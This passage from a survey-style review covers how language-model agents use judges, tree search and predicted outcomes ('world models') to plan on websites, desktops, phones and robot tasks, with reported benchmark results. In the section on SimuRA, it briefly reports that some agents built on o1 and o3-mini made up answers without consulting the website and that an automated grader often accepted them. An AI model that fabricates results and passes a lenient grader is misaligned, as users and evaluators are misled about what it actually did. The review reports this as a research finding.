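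Changing the question worked better than repeating it. The researchers first showed the model the task and the opening screenshot and asked how people usually complete such tasks. The model then judged the run, using its own description as a reference. It caught 71% of failures, up from 47%, but accepted 84% of successes, down from 90%. When the judge could send an agent back to work, the agent's success rate rose from 45% to 46% with the original version and to 54% with the two-step version.

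It is hard to tell how much of Koh and colleagues' remaining gap comes from bias of this kind. They report results for at most 20 judgments per page, and going from five to 20 still added 4.5 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from finer ranking. A single judgment allows only three scores, while an average of 20 allows 41, so averaging breaks ties.

### When tree search beats choosing among finished attempts

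A simpler way to use a judge is *re-ranking*, in which the agent makes several complete attempts and the judge picks one. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate the judge must be before tree search does better than re-ranking. They used two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird, which the model answers by writing a query, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, which it answers by writing a short program.

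The experiment used a simulated judge to control accuracy. A program compared each answer with the correct one and computed a true score s. It returned s with probability τ and the reversed score 1 − s otherwise. Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when τ was 0.8 or below. At 0.9, its results rose sharply and it began to do better than re-ranking. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

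Tree search is more sensitive to scoring errors because it acts on scores before an answer is finished. If a wrong first line gets a high score, the search continues from that line and may never return to the right one. The researchers' version also gave each step the highest score among its simulated completions. If a judge reverses 20% of scores, a wrong step with five completions would get a falsely high score 67% of the time.

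An accurate judge didn't guarantee that tree search would beat re-ranking. Even with a perfect judge, tree search was clearly better only on Spider, where it scored 76.2% against 71.0%. GPT-3.5, a real judge, ranked a correct query above a wrong one about 90% of the time when it could see what each query returned, though this measure differs somewhat from τ. With that judge, tree search solved 66.0% of Spider questions and re-ranking solved 67.0%.

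The 90% figure is probably not a general rule. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, tree search reached 37%, while re-ranking with the same GPT-4o judge levelled off at about 30%. That judge was unlikely to be 90% accurate, since the newer GPT-4.1 judged only 67% of VisualWebArena runs correctly in tests by Andrade and colleagues. One likely reason tree search did better is that an early wrong click can ruin a whole attempt on a website, and tree search lets the agent detect a wrong page and leave it.

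The same experiment gives a rough comparison of the judge and the search. Switching from re-ranking to tree search with the same judge added 7 points, while going from one judgment to 20 with the same search added 8.5 points.

### WebOperator and its successors

By December 2025, tree search with GPT-4o had reached 54.6% on WebArena, up from Koh and colleagues' 19.2%. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) achieved this mainly by changing how the agent proposes actions and goes back. It rejects clicks on disabled buttons, merges duplicate suggestions and postpones actions that might be irreversible. Before going back, it replays the route in a separate browser tab and stops if the pages have changed. If an action turns out to have altered data on the site, it discards the earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.

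WebOperator's judge scores each action before the agent takes it. GPT-4o writes a checklist of steps for the task, then estimates how far the action would advance each one. This is safer on a live site, but the judge has to predict the action's outcome instead of scoring the real one. Prediction errors therefore affect the score again, and there is no predicted page to check for them.

The researchers added the parts one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks:

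| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% |
| Invalid actions filtered out | 53.5% |
| Several varied candidates per step | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search added | 51.6% |
| Full system | 60.0% |

Of the 19 extra tasks that the full system solved, 11 came from better proposals, before any tree search. Adding plain tree search then lost five tasks, and adding rules for choosing actions and going back safely gained 13. Dihan and colleagues also found that raising the step limit from five to 20 increased the success rate on the full benchmark from 24.4% to 54.6%. Part of the system's lead over Koh and colleagues' agent, which could take only five actions, therefore comes from its higher step limit.

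Dihan and colleagues did not try a different judge, so their experiment doesn't show how much the judge contributed. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which introduced the checklist method, compares judges. A GPT-4o-mini agent solved 23.6% of 165 WebArena tasks without search. It improved only slightly when GPT-4o-mini also chose among its candidates, but reached 34.5% with a judge trained for the purpose.

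Scores have continued to rise in 2026, but the agents differ in too many ways to attribute the increase to either the judge or the search. *WebUncertainty* (2026) reports 46.9% on WebArena for a tree-search agent using the older GPT-4-Turbo, and *WebChallenger* (2026) reports 56.3% for an agent using an open model.

A more recent design does not score pages. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TreeFlex* that a score for one state in isolation soon goes out of date, because the value of returning to that state depends on what the other branches have revealed. Their model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. They trained it on research questions and software repairs. It solved 54.9% of a standard set of 500 repairs, compared with 45.2% for the best competing method they trained. The model still judges at the end,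 when it reads a proposed solution and decides whether to accept it or continue searching.

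## WebDreamer and pages the model only imagines

Koh and colleagues' method of resetting a site and replaying the route works only on copied websites. On a live site, an agent can't undo placing an order or deleting a message, and replaying the route could place the order twice. Gu and colleagues could not include tree search when they compared agents on live websites. Their system, WebDreamer, scores predicted pages instead of visited ones. The journal version of their 2024 paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

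### From screenshot to click

WebDreamer follows *model predictive control*, an established engineering method in which the controller plans again after every step. In the main version, GPT-4o fills all the language-model roles:

1. **Propose.** The model receives the user's request and a screenshot of the page, and the program samples several possible actions.
2. **Filter.** A second prompt asks the model to drop actions that are very unlikely to help. It must keep at least one, and it should keep any that might pay off later.
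3. **Predict.** For each remaining action, the model describes in words what would appear, disappear or change on the page. This prompt contains the screenshot and the action but not the user's request.
4. **Score.** The judge reads the request, the current page and the predicted changes, and rates the outcome on the same three-level scale that Koh and colleagues used. The program averages several ratings.
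5. **Act and repeat.** The browser carries out the action with the highest average. The agent looks at the real page that results and starts again.

In the paper's example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. WebDreamer simulates two steps ahead for each option. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. A single rating can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so 0.8 must be an average, for instance of three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5. The agent has not seen the Electronics page when WebDreamer scores the click, so the score depends on GPT-4o's knowledge of how shops arrange their goods.

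The judge must also assess how reliable the prediction is. According to its prompt, the predicted changes may not match the real website, and an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. But the judge has no access to the real next page, so it can only check whether the description is plausible.

### Success rates with different predictors

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a *reactive* agent, which picks an action without simulating anything. They also swapped the model that makes the predictions and kept GPT-4o as the judge.

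| What predicts the outcomes | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger one | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B, the small model after training | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Real visits (tree search) | 26.2% | – | – |

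On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, WebDreamer, using GPT-4o's predictions, completed 14 more than the reactive agent. Tree search, which visits the real pages, completed six more than WebDreamer, but WebDreamer was about four times as fast. On the classified-ads site, WebDreamer took three minutes per task, compared with twelve and a half minutes for tree search and just over one for the reactive agent.

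The other two benchmarks use live websites. The gain was 11 tasks out of 100 on Online-Mind2Web and five out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live. Scoring is less certain on Online-Mind2Web, which uses an automatic evaluator that agrees with people 85% of the time. Mind2Web-Live counts a task as done only if the agent passes every key step that annotators marked. All these figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether WebDreamer places fewer mistaken orders, and avoiding those was much of the reason for predicting outcomes.

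Since the judge stayed the same, the rows show how much the predictor matters. With the untrained small model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks, so poor predictions can cancel the whole benefit of planning.

Training recovered most of the loss. To train Dreamer-7B, the researchers had a program click and type on random websites and capture each page before and after an action. They then instructed a larger model to describe each change at a high level and skip trivial details, which produced 3.1 million examples. Dreamer-7B therefore learned to predict the changes that the larger model treated as important, which might not include changes to cancellation terms in small print.

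Gu and colleagues also tested the predictor and judge together on 44 tasks for which they had recorded correct actions. With GPT-4o's predictions, the judge scored the correct action at least as high as the wrong one in 87% of pairs, but it did so for every alternative at every step in only 52% of tasks. Both figures count ties as correct, so they somewhat overstate how often the judge preferred the correct action.

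### Scoring actions without predictions

To check whether the gain came just from having a judge compare several actions, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the judge score each proposed action directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full system. Removing the filtering step also lowered the success rate, because simulations of irrelevant actions added noise.

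The size of the improvement is somewhat surprising, because GPT-4o wrote the predictions, so they contained no facts about the website that it lacked. A likely explanation is that describing the outcome first makes the model use knowledge that it doesn't use when it rates an action immediately, much as chain-of-thought prompting does, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The result also didn't hold when Nguyen and colleagues adapted WebDreamer to desktop tasks in 2026. They found no gain over a judge that saw only the proposed actions.

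### Why looking further ahead did worse

Gu and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three steps on Online-Mind2Web. All three beat the reactive agent, but one step did best, so the main results use a horizon of one, even though looking further ahead should help when an action's benefit comes only later.

To look two steps ahead, the model has to propose a second action on a page that exists only as a description of changes, without the numbered list of buttons and links that comes with a real page. Gu and colleagues attributed the poorer results mainly to the model's tendency, mentioned earlier, to imagine useful-looking actions that the predicted page doesn't offer. These imagined steps looked partly right whatever the first action had been, so the judge had little basis for choosing between first actions.

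Suppose a shop sells external disks only under "Electronics". One step ahead, the model predicts that the Electronics page lists computers and storage and that the wrong category's page lists paper and desks, so the judge might score them 0.5 and 0. Two steps ahead, the model imagines clicking on an external disk in both cases, so both rollouts end on a disk's product page and score 0.5. The score for the right action has no error, but the score for the wrong one is 0.5 too high. An equal error in both scores would have left the ranking unchanged, but this one leaves the two actions tied.

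Errors also accumulate over the steps of a rollout. If each predicted step independently had an 80% chance of being right, all three steps would be right only 51% of the time. More rollouts would probably not reduce the drift towards success, because they all share it.

WebDreamer's prediction prompt leaves out the user's request, but the request still influences the rollout through the imagined actions. The format of the predictions may matter too. Li and colleagues note in their survey that descriptions of changes work about as well as predicted page code over short horizons but deteriorate fastest over longer ones.

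Some newer systems also plan only a few steps ahead. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) trains a model to write plans that include predicted consequences. It cuts these plans to at most two steps for web questions with highly uncertain operations.

### WMA and SimuRA

Chae and colleagues built their agent, WMA ("world-model-augmented"), at about the same time as WebDreamer. They trained the predictor and the judge separately, each from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. For the predictor, they recorded about 14,000 steps on WebArena's sites. A matching algorithm listed the page elements each step had added, deleted or updated, and a language model turned the list into a short description for the predictor to learn.

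The judge was trained on recorded tasks to estimate progress, so an action at step 3 of a 10-step task had a target score of 0.3. It learned to recognize how far along a task was, which is slightly different from learning whether a page satisfies the request. It did only a little better than a prompted GPT-4o-mini without this training, with success rates of 13.5% and 12.7% respectively.

The predictor made more difference. With GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions on 200 WebArena tasks, Chae and colleagues compared four versions:

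| What the judge sees | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The action only | 18.0% |
| A description from an untrained GPT-4o-mini | 17.5% |
| A full page from a trained predictor | 14.5% |
| A description of changes from a trained predictor | 22.0% |

Here, using the untrained model's predictions worked no better than using no predictions, unlike in WebDreamer's ablation. One possible reason is that the predictor was weaker than the full GPT-4o that WebDreamer used. Full-page predictions did worst, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click and the repeated text obscures the change.

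The benefit also depended on the website. On the map site, WMA raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 11.6% to 22.3%, but on the shopping site only from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that the wide range of search results makes a shopping site hard to learn. A model can learn that a search leads to a list of products, but it can't infer from general knowledge which products the site stocks.

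*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025), now called *SiRA*, went further by describing everything in words. GPT-4o first summarises the current page. It then proposes broad intentions, such as narrowing a search to direct flights, predicts the summary that would follow each one, and scores that summary. It then turns the best intention into a specific click. The model predicts only one step ahead, but one intention can cover several clicks. The judge receives only summaries, so a detail missing from the first summary can't affect the score unless the prediction happens to restore it.

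| System | Predictor | Judge | Benchmark | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMA | Trained Llama | Separately trained Llama | WebArena | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| SimuRA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | WebArena, 100 tasks | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| SimuRA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | FlightQA | 14.4% | 32.2% |

FlightQA is Deng and colleagues' own set of 90 questions, each asking for flights that meet three to eight conditions. SimuRA's gain on FlightQA is the largest in the table, mainly because the agent reached an answer more often. It answered 35 questions with prediction and got 29 right, compared with 15 answered and 13 right without prediction. The share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44% to 19%.

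Prediction may not explain all of the improvement, though. The version without it took the first intention the model suggested, while the full version sampled 20 and had a judge choose among them. Deng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a version in which the judge scores the intentions alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the predictions and how much from having several intentions to choose from.

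### When one model predicts and judges

In WebDreamer and SimuRA, the same model predicts an outcome and judges whether it is good, so the same mistake could affect both the prediction and the judgment. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, so this is an inference from how the systems work.

In the hotel example, GPT-4o might have wrongly learned that a certain chain always allows free cancellation. It would then predict a booking page with free cancellation as the world model and give that page a high score as the judge. The error would lie almost entirely in the prediction, as it did when the prediction left out the refund terms.

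But WebDreamer's prompt also instructs the judge to doubt unreasonable predictions, which would lower their scores. This negative judge error would offset some of the positive prediction error, unless the judge shares the world model's false belief. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts free cancellation for 20 rooms. A judge with independent knowledge might catch ten of these errors, while a judge with the same false belief would catch none. The shared error is a bias, so averaging would not remove it.

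The available comparisons don't show how large this effect is. After extra training on VisualWebArena's own sites, Dreamer-7B matched GPT-4o as a predictor for the GPT-4o judge. Both scored 23.2% in a breakdown by site, which puts GPT-4o one task lower than the main results do. If shared beliefs did great harm, a separate predictor might be expected to do better. But Dreamer-7B is also much smaller than GPT-4o, so its weaker general knowledge could hide any benefit of being independent of the judge. WMA's two models are separate, but both started from the same Llama model and may have kept some of the same false beliefs.

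Using one model also has advantages. Li and colleagues point out that separate models can differ in vocabulary and level of detail, so the planner may misinterpret the world model's output. They don't consider either shared or separate models better in general.

In SimuRA's evaluation, the same model, GPT-4o, also graded the FlightQA answers, because flight prices change too quickly for a fixed answer key. The grader was given the real pages the agent had visited, which should make it harder to fool than a judge reading predictions. Even so, when Deng and colleagues ran a simpler agent on OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models, it often made up answers without using the website, and the grader accepted these answers at what they call "significant rates". The researchers left those agents out of the comparison. SimuRA's results on WebArena, where the gain was four tasks out of 100, don't depend on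 this grader.

### How faithful text world models are in 2026

In 2024, language models that hadn't been trained for the task were poor at predicting web pages. Chae and colleagues showed four leading models a page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages would follow. The models averaged 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Trained models now do much better, at least in simple environments. In *From Word to World* (2026), Li and colleagues tested trained world models in five text environments. They report single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured household and science games, but markedly lower accuracy on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Accuracy in the games stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded runs, while accuracy on WebShop was still improving at 70,000. *WebWorld* (2026) trained a world model for the open web on about a million recorded runs.

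WebWorld's predictor, like WMA's, receives the user's instruction as an input. This could encourage optimistic predictions that match what the customer wants, even though a shop's stock doesn't depend on it. Neither system's published results isolate this effect.

The accuracy of single predictions is not enough to judge a world model for planning. The *consistency ratio* measures what share of the runs that succeed in the world model also succeed in the real environment. If 50 plans succeed in simulation and 40 of those work in reality, the ratio is 0.8, and the other ten are false positives. Li and colleagues report that the ratio stays high in structured environments and drops in open-ended ones unless something ties the predictions to real observations. Even an imperfect world model can be useful for checking actions. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o improved its result on WebShop by 5.5%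 when it used a world model to test actions before taking them.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) attributes simulation failures to a basic mismatch between language models, which generate likely text, and software, which follows exact rules. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), EnvSimBench scores the text an environment returns separately from the change in its underlying state. The distinction matters for irreversible actions, since a world model can predict a convincing "order cancelled" message for an order that the shop would still send.

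More training also makes predictions more faithful. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that fidelity improved over the course of reinforcement learning. But a prediction can resemble the real page closely and still omit the one product the user wanted. *Beyond State Consistency* therefore proposes asking whether the agent would make the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one. Li and colleagues describe a training reward of this kind:

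$$R = -\big|\log \pi(a \mid \hat{s}') - \log \pi(a \mid s')\big|$$

Here ŝ′ is the predicted page, s′ is the real one, and π is the probability that a fixed reference agent takes the recorded next action a. The highest possible reward is 0, which the world model gets when the agent is equally likely to take that action on both pages. This reward trains the world model to keep the details that the reference agent uses. If that agent ignores cancellation terms, the world model can leave them out without lowering its reward.

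## Computer-use agents shown the true future

More accurate predictions help an agent only if its judge can use them. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested the limiting case by replacing predictions with real outcomes. Their agents operate a desktop computer. Before each step, a program tries every candidate action on a copy of the machine and gives the judge screenshots of the results. This removes prediction error, so any remaining failures must come from the judge, the proposed actions or the way the agent carries them out.

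### Copying the computer

The researchers used 360 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on an Ubuntu desktop, such as changing a browser setting or the colour of a slide number. The benchmark's own scripts check the results. The same model acts as policy and judge, in most of the comparisons Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. A second model converts an instruction such as "click the red button" into screen coordinates. Each step works as follows:

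1. The policy proposes three candidate actions, and the program saves the state of the virtual machine, including its memory and disk.
2. The program loads this state into three other virtual machines and carries out one candidate in each.
3. If the horizon is two or three steps, the policy looks at the real screen in each copy and chooses the next action there.
4. The judge receives the task, the history and the screenshots from all three copies, and ranks the candidates.
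5. The agent carries out the top-ranked candidate on the main machine and plans again.

The researchers compared 237,709 screens from the copies with the screens that later appeared on the main machine, and fewer than 1% differed. Most of the differences came from web pages that had changed in the meantime, for example by showing a new advertisement.

This is mainly a way to test judges, because restoring a virtual machine doesn't recall an email that one of the copies has sent.

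In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) improved computer-use agents by giving them online tutorials along with written predictions of outcomes. They compared this system with WebDreamer and with an agent that read tutorials before acting, but not with a judge that read tutorials and saw no predictions. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also included that comparison.

### Success rates with real screenshots

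These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 steps per task, averaged over three runs:

| What the judge sees besides the actions | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| WebDreamer's predictions, one step ahead | 47.0% | – |
| WebDreamer's predictions, two steps | 47.5% | – |
| *R-WoM* predictions, one step | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| *R-WoM* predictions, two steps | 49.4% | 51.5% |
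| Real screenshots, one step | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 50.6% | 57.7% |
| Real screenshots, three steps | – | 58.0% |

Without tutorials, seeing one real step ahead didn't help the agent, and seeing two real steps ahead added 3.2 percentage points, or about 12 tasks. Imperfect predictions in words did nearly as well, at 49.4%. With a limit of 15 steps per task, seeing two real steps ahead added 4.2 points, perhaps because the agent has fewer steps to recover from a mistake.

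With tutorials, real screenshots added 0.6 points at most. The judge alone scored 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs, so this comparison could easily miss a gain of a few points. But the other comparisons gave similar results. Across the six comparisons, which covered three Qwen models at both step limits, seeing three real steps ahead added an average of 0.4 points.

Accuracy still matters because a bad prediction can mislead a judge that would have chosen well without it. With tutorials, the text predictions lowered the success rate by 3 to 6 points, while the real screenshots did not. A perfect predictor would avoid this loss even where it brought no improvement.

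### What the tutorials supply

A tutorial often contains the same information as a prediction, such as which menu opens which dialog, and it also states which action to take. The judge can then compare each candidate with the written steps instead of working out which future looks best. Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason the screenshots added so little.

Their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They also gave the tutorial to the policy and the judge separately, again with 50 steps and no look at the future:

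| Who reads the tutorial | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 47.4% |
| The judge only | 47.9% |
| The policy only | 55.4% |
| Both | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came from better proposals, which seeing one step ahead can't provide because the judge can only choose among the candidates it receives. Giving the judge the tutorial added 0.5 or 2.0 points, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers didn't test giving the tutorial only to the policy and real screenshots to the judge, which would show whether screenshots can replace the tutorial for the judge.

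The tutorials were also unusually relevant because each covered the exact task. For 110 tasks, a person found a tutorial online and checked it by following it. For the other 250, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote one, using the task and a screenshot of the starting state. When the researchers compared both kinds on the same 110 tasks, the generated tutorials worked about as well as the human-checked ones. An agent with web access could therefore get similar help easily.

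Real screenshots were most useful where a tutorial was wrong or incomplete. In one task in Celestia, an astronomy program, the agent had to travel to Neptune within five steps. According to the tutorial, it could select Neptune in a list and then press G, double-click or right-click. Pressing G works only after clicking on the main view, a step missing from the tutorial. Without screenshots, the agent pressed G and ran out of steps before it could try the alternatives. With screenshots, the judge could see that only right-clicking opened a menu with a "Goto" option, and the agent finished in four steps.

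Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ScienceBoard, a set of 169 tasks in six scientific programs, including Celestia. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B and tutorials, seeing two real steps ahead raised the success rate in Celestia from 41.4% to 54.5%, but lowered it from 28.2% to 16.7% in Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs. Across all six programs, the rate barely changed, from 48.3% to 49.3%. Each program has only 16 to 34 tasks, but the loss in Lean also appeared with Qwen3-VL-32B, which went from solving four of 26 tasks to solving none. The researchers suggest that screenshots help when an action has an obvious visible effect, such as opening a website or creating a file. In denser interfaces, the relevant change can be hard to spot.

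### What went wrong in 2,116 failed runs

Nguyen and colleagues collected 2,116 failed OSWorld runs in which the judge was shown real screenshots. The most common cause of failure was misjudging whether the task was done. Usually, the policy and the judge both treated the current screen as satisfying the request, so the agent stopped too early. The second most common cause was misreading progress, for example when the judge kept choosing an action that had already failed.

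A judge can also miss that a task is complete. In one run, the user asked the agent to reopen the last browser tab they had closed, and the agent did so by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T. The policy then proposed three actions: stop and report success, press the same keys again, or click on a tab. The correct choice was to stop, but the judge wrote that stopping "does nothing and is not useful". It ranked pressing the keys again first because that brought up the browser's history page, which it treated as a sign that the tab had been restored.

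The screenshots in this run were accurate, so the error came from the judge alone. Stopping is hard for a judge to compare with other actions because it produces no new screenshot. The prompt instructed the judge to assess stopping from the current screen, but the judge still preferred the action with a visible result.

In another run, the agent had to record several years of conference awards in a spreadsheet and had already entered the 2022 award. One candidate action searched for the 2021 papers, and another switched back to the spreadsheet. The judge chose the switch because the spreadsheet contained award data, which looked like progress. All three copies of the machine contained the same data, but only one had it on screen. A real screenshot shows only part of an outcome, so even with a perfect prediction of the next screen, the judge still has to work out what the action changed.

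The failure counts are less certain than these examples. The researchers read the runs for 30 tasks, defined nine causes of failure and had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the rest of the runs. Its label for the main cause matched theirs 90% of the time, but its instructions favoured the most common cause, misjudged success. Gemini had to choose the latest decisive error and, if the agent had reported success on an unfinished task, prefer misjudged success over earlier mistakes. An agent that edited the wrong cell at step 4 and reported success at step 10 would therefore usually count as having misjudged success, so the counts are better evidence of how runs ended than of where they first went wrong.

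### Agents that decide when to look ahead

Nguyen and colleagues gave their judge screenshots for every candidate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent choose at each turn whether to act for real or try an action in an exact clone of its environment. They tested nine models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding an object's location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

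Access to the clone lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged, and raised two. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick's fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5-mini gained two points and GPT-5 gained one. Llama-4-Maverick used the clone in nearly every run, and GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of them.

When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks. Part of this loss may have occurred because each simulated action in the paper's algorithm uses up one of the agent's limited turns, leaving fewer for real moves. Runs with more simulations also failed more often, but harder problems would probably prompt more simulations anyway.

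The individual runs that the researchers examined are more informative. Agents often repeated actions in a loop or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several would have been more useful. Nguyen and colleagues' design prevents this last problem by always testing three candidates, but the benefit was still small.

### Stronger judges

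Both experiments used judges with no special training in interpreting future outcomes, and all of Nguyen and colleagues' models came from the Qwen family. A more capable judge might make better use of the same information. Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 3,000 decisions from recorded phone tasks. For each decision, the model Code2World predicted the screen that would follow each of up to three candidate actions. The researchers changed the judge while keeping these predictions fixed, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the recorded action.

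| How the agent chooses | Correct choices, compared with the policy's first choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads the predictions | −1.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the predictions | +1.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 reads the predictions | +2.5 points |
| A trained judge sees no predictions | +6.3 points |

The same predictions reduced accuracy with the weakest judge and increased it with the stronger ones, so a world model's usefulness depends on the judge. A perfect judge would have gained 12.3 points, and even Opus 4.8 gained only a fifth of that. Opus's gain fell to 1.2 points when it received the predicted screens as plain text or as a structured list of screen elements.

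The trained judge in the last row is based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It learned from about 26,000 recorded decisions to score an action from the goal and the current screen alone. To find out whether predictions would improve it further, Tang and colleagues trained a second judge in the same way, with the predicted screen as an additional input. They define the *decision value* of a world model W as the difference between the two:

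$$DV_M(W) = M(\text{judge with predictions}) - M(\text{judge without predictions})$$

M can be any measure of good choices, and here it is the chance that a correct action scores higher than an incorrect one. The policy's own confidence achieved 0.775 on this measure, and the trained judge achieved 0.957. Adding the predictions changed the judge's result by at most 0.0005. The judge probably learned from the recordings much of what a tutorial teaches, namely which action usually comes next.

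There was an exception on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks. When Qwen3-VL-8B proposed the actions, an agent that looked ahead solved 38.9% of tasks, and one with a trained judge solved 32.0%. When the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B proposed them, the agent with the trained judge solved more, 44.4% compared with 40.8%.

Tang and colleagues' predictions were also imperfect. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* that models of this kind often reproduce the current screen even when the real one would change a great deal. Such a prediction gives the judge almost no new information. Nguyen and colleagues tested an untrained judge with perfect predictions, and Tang and colleagues tested a trained judge with imperfect ones, so neither experiment shows what a trained judge could do with perfect predictions.

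### Training an agent to use predictions

Yu and colleagues trained a judge both to choose the right action and to predict the next screen in a compressed internal form. Once trained, the judge scores actions directly without generating a screen. In live phone tasks, its success rate was up to 40.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of systems that generate predicted screens and then read them. Learning to predict consequences may therefore help during training, even if a separate prediction adds little afterwards.

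*WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) trains an agent that reads predictions. It applies reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with phone screens that Code2World generated. While reasoning, the agent can request a prediction for an action and then revise that action. In one example, it considers clicking on a search bar, the predicted screen shows no change, and it moves the click to the left.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the original model succeeded 22.4% of the time. Prompting it to look ahead with Code2World raised this to 28.7%, and the trained agent reached 39.8%. During training, the number of predictions the agent requested fell from about 4.2 per task to 1.8, while its reward rose.

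This is evidence that training can make an agent with access to predictions much better, but it isn't clear how much the predictions contribute. Removing the agent's written reasoning lowered its score by 5.2 points, and removing the part of the reward that regulates how often it requests predictions lowered it by 2.6. The researchers didn't test the trained agent with predictions switched off. UI-R1, a similar agent that learned without a world model, scored 30.8%, but its training differed in other ways too. Han and Qian also trained the agent that acts, which has no separate judge, so some of the gain could come from proposing better actions.

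Judges can also use real outcomes well in re-ranking. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) had a judge choose among ten finished attempts at each OSWorld task. With GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, scoring each attempt separately from 1 to 5 raised the rate only from 49.8% to 50.4%, but a different judging method raised it to 60.2%.

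In the more successful method, a model compares the screenshots before and after each action, with a close-up of the area around each click, and writes down what changed. The judge then reads these accounts of all ten attempts together. Judging is easier here in one way than in Nguyen and colleagues' method, because the judge sees how each attempt ended and doesn't have to assess whether a half-finished task is going well. But the written accounts also address the mistake in the spreadsheet example, because they separate what an action changed from what was already there.

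## Robot video plans scored by a vision-language model

Much of what matters about the outcome of a robot's actions is hard to put into words. The sentence "the blocks are in a row" leaves out the position of the gripper and whether a block is about to topple. Some robot planners therefore predict outcomes as short videos, and a judge compares the images with the goal text. *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early planner of this kind and described how its search can pick videos that score well only because the video model has made a mistake.

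### From a sentence to a video plan

In the main experiments, a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. The planner receives a goal text, such as an instruction to group the blocks by colour, and one image of the table. It keeps two partial plans, or *beams*, and extends each of them in rounds:

1. PaLM-E, a vision-language model from Google, looks at the last image of the plan and proposes four short text actions.
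2. A video model generates four different 16-frame videos for each action, which gives 16 possible continuations.
3. PaLM-E, now acting as the judge, estimates how many steps remain between each continuation and the goal.
4. The program adds the video with the fewest remaining steps to the plan.
5. Every fifth round, the program drops the lower-scoring plan and replaces it with a copy of the better one.

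After 16 rounds, the program returns the plan with the higher score. By then it has generated 512 short videos, which takes about half an hour. In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^*_{1:H} = \arg\max_{x_{1:H}} J(x_H, g), \qquad J(x_H, g) = -\big(\text{estimated steps from } x_H \text{ to the goal } g\big)$$

where x₁ to x_H are the predicted images. The score depends only on the last image, so it contains no information about how the blocks got there.

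A separate controller then uses each image in turn as a short-term goal and moves the arm to match it. The robot carries out only the beginning of the plan before planning again from a new camera image.

### A judge trained on successful runs

Most of the web agents used prompted general models as judges. Du and colleagues instead fine-tuned PaLM-E on recorded robot runs. Each training example paired a goal with an image from a run that achieved it, and the model learned to predict how many steps were left in that run. The block experiments used about 20,000 runs, roughly half of them simulated, with several hundred goals.

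This training limits which goals the judge can score reliably. It will return a number for "put the blocks where a toddler can't reach them", even though its training data has no runs that show what such an arrangement looks like or how long it takes to reach. Du and colleagues measured success on just three goals, which they chose because a program could check them easily, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. They also trained a version on a large mix of other data and showed it handling some new objects. However, when they asked for an octopus toy that was missing from the training data, the video model generated a gripper with octopus arms.

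The number of remaining steps also can't distinguish a careful plan from one that scrapes the table on the way, if both end in the same image.

### Video plans and executed plans

Du and colleagues first tested the video plans without running them on a robot. They generated 50 videos for each goal and method and judged by eye whether the goal state appeared at any point.
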